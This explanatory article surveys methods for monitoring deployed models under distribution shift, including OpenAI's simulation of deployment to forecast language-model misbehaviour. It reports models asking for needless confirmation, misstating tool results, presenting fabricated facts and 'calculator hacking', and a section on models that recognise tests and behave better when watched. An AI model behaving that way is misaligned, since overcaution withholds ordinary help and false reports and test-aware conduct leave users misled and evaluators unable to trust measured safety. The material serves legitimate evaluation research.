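Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a test that one can check after every new label. It tracks the average error since monitoring began and raises an alarm when

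L_t > U_S + ε

U_S is an upper confidence bound on the source error, and ε is the increase the user will tolerate. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average error so far, constructed to hold at all times at once. If the average error never exceeds the source error by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual drift, as long as the loss has fixed limits and the cases are independent.

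With 8% error on 10,000 source cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a U_S of about 9.4% at 97.5% confidence. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm sounds once L_t exceeds 14.4%. If the true error is 17.5%, L_t will eventually exceed that threshold, and it will do so sooner with bounds tighter than Hoeffding's.

Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a model's error rose too far. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, although people would probably find that change the least troublesome. The test raised no alarm for corruptions that barely reduced the model's accuracy, whereas a test for changes in the inputs could have flagged them all.

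Averaging over the whole past can make the test slow. Suppose the error is 8% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 17.5%. The average doesn't reach 13% until 111 weeks later, even if the hospital measures every error perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This procedure no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

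The test needs true labels, and any delay in getting them delays the alarm. If it takes 30 days to know whether a patient recovered, the hospital can't detect a fault in less than 30 days.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Some models keep adjusting to unlabelled data during use, which is called test-time adaptation. This can help after a shift, but it can also degrade a model until it gives the same answer to every input. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the sequential test to such models and removes the need for target labels, building on a label-free test from 2024.

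Their method counts how often the model is uncertain, meaning that its confidence is below a threshold. For the share of wrong answers, the bound is essentially

target error ≥ share of uncertain target cases − share of source cases that were uncertain but right

Suppose the classifier was uncertain but right for 4% of patients at the first hospital, and is uncertain about 20% at the second. Its error at the second hospital is then at least 16%. This bound holds only if the share of patients there for whom it is uncertain but right is at most 4% plus the share for whom it is confident but wrong. The method recalculates the confidence threshold on labelled source data as the model adapts, because some kinds of adaptation make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

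Confident mistakes can't break this assumption, but they can hide a failure, as they can with other confidence-based methods. The guarantee limits false alarms, but the test may still miss harmful shifts.

Schirmer and colleagues found that the test raised an alarm within 25 steps on very noisy ImageNet images, for every adaptation method they tried. It raised no alarm on ordinary images or on the FMoW satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer for every input. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, confidence was a poor guide, so they had to use a different measure. The assumption, which can only be checked with target labels, also failed throughout the test on noisy images for a model that did not adapt, so the method is less suitable for the fixed models that most hospitals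 use.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels together with many synthetic ones from another model, such as a large language model. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the language model's diagnosis for 14% of unlabelled patients. Among patients with a known diagnosis, it disagrees with the language model for 13% but is actually wrong for 18%. The estimated error is

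14% + (18% − 13%) = 19%

The correction in brackets removes the average bias of the synthetic labels. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds regardless of their quality, although poor labels make the estimate noisier and delay the alarm. But the true labels have to come from a random sample of current patients. If doctors check only the patients they are worried about, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

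## Forecasts of language model behaviour checked against deployment

A pneumonia detector makes one kind of prediction, and a later diagnosis shows whether it was right. People ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT for recipes, legal advice, computer code and jokes, and most of these requests have no single right answer. Developers therefore count specific kinds of bad reply, such as those that invent the result of a web search. A grader, usually another language model, marks each reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average mark is the rate of that behaviour. This rate is a risk in the sense defined earlier, but an assistant has a separate risk for each kind of misbehaviour.

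The source distribution is also hard to define. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models, describes their training data only as public internet content, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. That description is too general to draw a test sample from, and such a broad mixture probably contains something like almost any request. The practical comparison is therefore between the prompts evaluators use before release (the source) and the requests users send afterwards (the target).

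A model can misbehave at very different rates in testing and in deployment. One of OpenAI's tests uses "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence in 16.9% of its replies to these prompts, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in real use, about 1,200 times less often. The test is deliberately hard, so its score can't be used to estimate how often users will see such a reply.

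### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now takes its test prompts from ordinary use instead:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
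4. Grade them for each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The notation r(X → Y) means the rate of a behaviour when model X continues conversations from the deployment of model Y. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, so the forecast is r(5.4 → 5.2) and the outcome is r(5.4), the rate in GPT-5.4's own deployment. The forecast will be good if people send GPT-5.4 requests similar to those they sent GPT-5.2 and the replay works like the live service.

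The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

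### Direction and exact rates

Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, all for extremist content, where no model had given a bad reply. Counting ties as wrong is defensible, since a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, and for changes of every size the scores were 17 and 16 of 24. The simulation's advantage in predicting direction therefore depends on a few cases.

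For exact rates, the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
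|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low, and the rate more than tripled when it was forecast to fall. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

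In the last three rows, simply assuming that nothing would change would have been more accurate. The planned comparison with that assumption scored each forecast q by how improbable it made the outcome. With K bad replies among N, the penalty is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty, which depends mostly on the common behaviours, was not lower (p = 0.66). Excluding the fabricated facts would have given the simulation the lower average, while excluding the tool results would have made its average higher by a much larger margin.

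The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than a forecast of "no change" for 8 of those 11 behaviours, compared with 3 of the other 9. This comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is, because "no change" is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 on those 11 behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

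The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and these did not significantly beat either baseline. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the replay more realistic and registered a second set. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. Over these three stages, the p-value for the comparison with rates estimated from challenging prompts went from 0.13 to 0.006 to 0.047. To their credit, the team published all three versions.

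### Changed prompts and an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different requests, or because the replay doesn't work like the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to outcome is then a product of two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

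The first factor measures the effect of changed prompts, because the model and the replay system are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second factor, the conversations come from the same deployment, so a faithful replay should give a ratio of 1, apart from chance variation.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies, in 10 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and in 15 when it replays those of GPT-5.2. The unfaithful replay lowers the forecast by a factor of 4, and the older prompts raise it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

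The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the live service, which they have since fixed. The problem resembles that of the hospital whose monitoring equipment gave different readings for the same patient. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can repair a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

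In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a median replay error of only a factor of 1.2 from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself. But improvements to the pipeline had changed it so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5.

The effect of changed prompts may not stay small either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and ran in the same product, but a model with new abilities could attract new kinds of request. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a jump in abilities. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users respond to the new model, although longer replays didn't improve the forecasts in early experiments.

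Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and call outside services, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A better judge might still tell them apart. OpenAI has since applied the method to a newer model, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more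 than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Error can also differ between tests and real use because a model can distinguish the two and behave differently in each. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly but also classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.12%. The rate in real use will be 1.9%, about 16 times as high, even if the requests are otherwise equally likely to prompt misbehaviour.

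Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about oversight or believed someone was testing its alignment. Some of the tests checked for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

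| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning reveals belief in an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its high accuracy also means that tests and real use share almost no inputs, so reweighting old test prompts to resemble real ones would hardly work.

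A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working, or may notice without changing its behaviour. There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, a monitor rated the influence of reasoning about oversight on one model's decisions at 51 in scheming tests and 73 in reward-hacking tests, compared with less than 0.1 in real use. These ratings don't measure how much misbehaviour the tests missed, which would require running the same tasks with and without the cues that reveal a test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

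### Training on one group and serving another

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how a model trained on some people's requests performs on other people's. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

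They built 192 shifts from the English prompts. In 64 of them the target prompts come from a later period than the training data, in 56 from a different group of users (grouped by when they joined and how much they wrote) and in 72 from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of Paris. They trained three fairly small base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. For each shift, one model trained on the source and one trained on the target's own conversations answered 100 new target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The table gives the results for the source-trained model:

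| Shift | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity measure, MAUVE, is 1 for identical distributions and averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the mean of the three figures for lost comparisons, not a 73% fall in accuracy. Like the Target Drop, the loss rate compares two models on the target data, but it counts only which model did better, so a model could lose 88% of comparisons by a small margin each time. For shifts over time, the source-trained model lost about 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties, where 50% would mean no difference.

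Similarity predicted the losses poorly across the three kinds of shift. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. The study design may partly explain this. In the shifts over time, the target-trained model learned from all months up to the target month, so its training data covered some of the same period as the other model's. In the other shifts, the two models learned from entirely different groups.

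A result of 87% to 2% is surprisingly one-sided for two models built on the same base. Heavy users often sent variations of one template, so the target-trained model may have been trained on near-copies of some test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum report no comparison between models trained on two random samples. Such a comparison would show how many losses occur without any shift. Their results are good evidence that training a small model on its own users' requests helps, but they don't show how large the error gap is, and a large general assistant may behave differently.

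### More queries from the same distribution

Harm can also grow after release when the distribution of requests stays the same and the error gap is zero, because the model answers many more queries. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while 10 million queries from users would produce about 100 such replies.

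Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such failures from tests in which none has occurred. For each test query they estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the behaviour, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by sampling many replies. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow predictably with the number of queries. The researchers convert each to a score

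ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries:

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. In this model, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. After two more tenfold increases, to one query in 100,000, it would be 6.91 × 0.75² ≈ 3.89, so p would be about 2%.

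Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Across all their settings for the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

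The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers adapt their requests to the model, so the assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse. The largest deployments in these experiments had about 100,000 queries, or 500,000 for one measure, while real systems can receive billions a day.

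Jones and colleagues' extrapolation would complement deployment simulation, which OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Developers could in principle apply the extrapolation to replayed conversations, but any error in the replay would then affect the extrapolation too.

### The model that users get

The error gap compares one fixed model on two distributions. If evaluators test a model f and users receive a different one, f′, the difference they observe is

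R_T(f′) − R_S(f) = [R_T(f′) − R_T(f)] + [R_T(f) − R_S(f)]

Only the second bracket is the error gap. The first comes from changing the model.

Providers can edit hidden instructions, filters or the model itself without announcing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers and seven companies that host models. All nine providers offer dated or versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of its model. A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached the same conclusion about 13 companies. In its tests, model behaviour varied with the language of the request, over 30 days and,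 for DeepSeek V3, between hosts.

The two audits show that a user who sees more errors than the safety report led them to expect can't tell whether the requests or the model changed. Neither audit proves that any company replaced a tested model with a worse one. Some products also switch between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. Developers kept training the router on user behaviour, and smaller models handled requests after a user reached a usage limit. The same request could therefore go to different models on different days.

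Testing can also leave out parts of the product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on its challenging prompts without the filters that protect users in the live service, so the tested system may do worse than the product. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a more extreme case, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. The version evaluated may soon no longer exist.

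### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers can't repeat OpenAI's main experiment because the conversations are private, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

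Some forecasts were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents and tools, which WildChat's short chats hardly cover. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader only raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

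Even these checks needed OpenAI's private data to establish the true rates. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so whether it works as well for other companies' models is unknown. Outside testers may also face legal obstacles, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

The forecast and the rate measured after release also depend on the same grader, an OpenAI model. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect while users encounter twice as many fabrications as reported. An outside group could detect this error by having people grade a random sample of real replies, but OpenAI would have to share some of its users' conversations.
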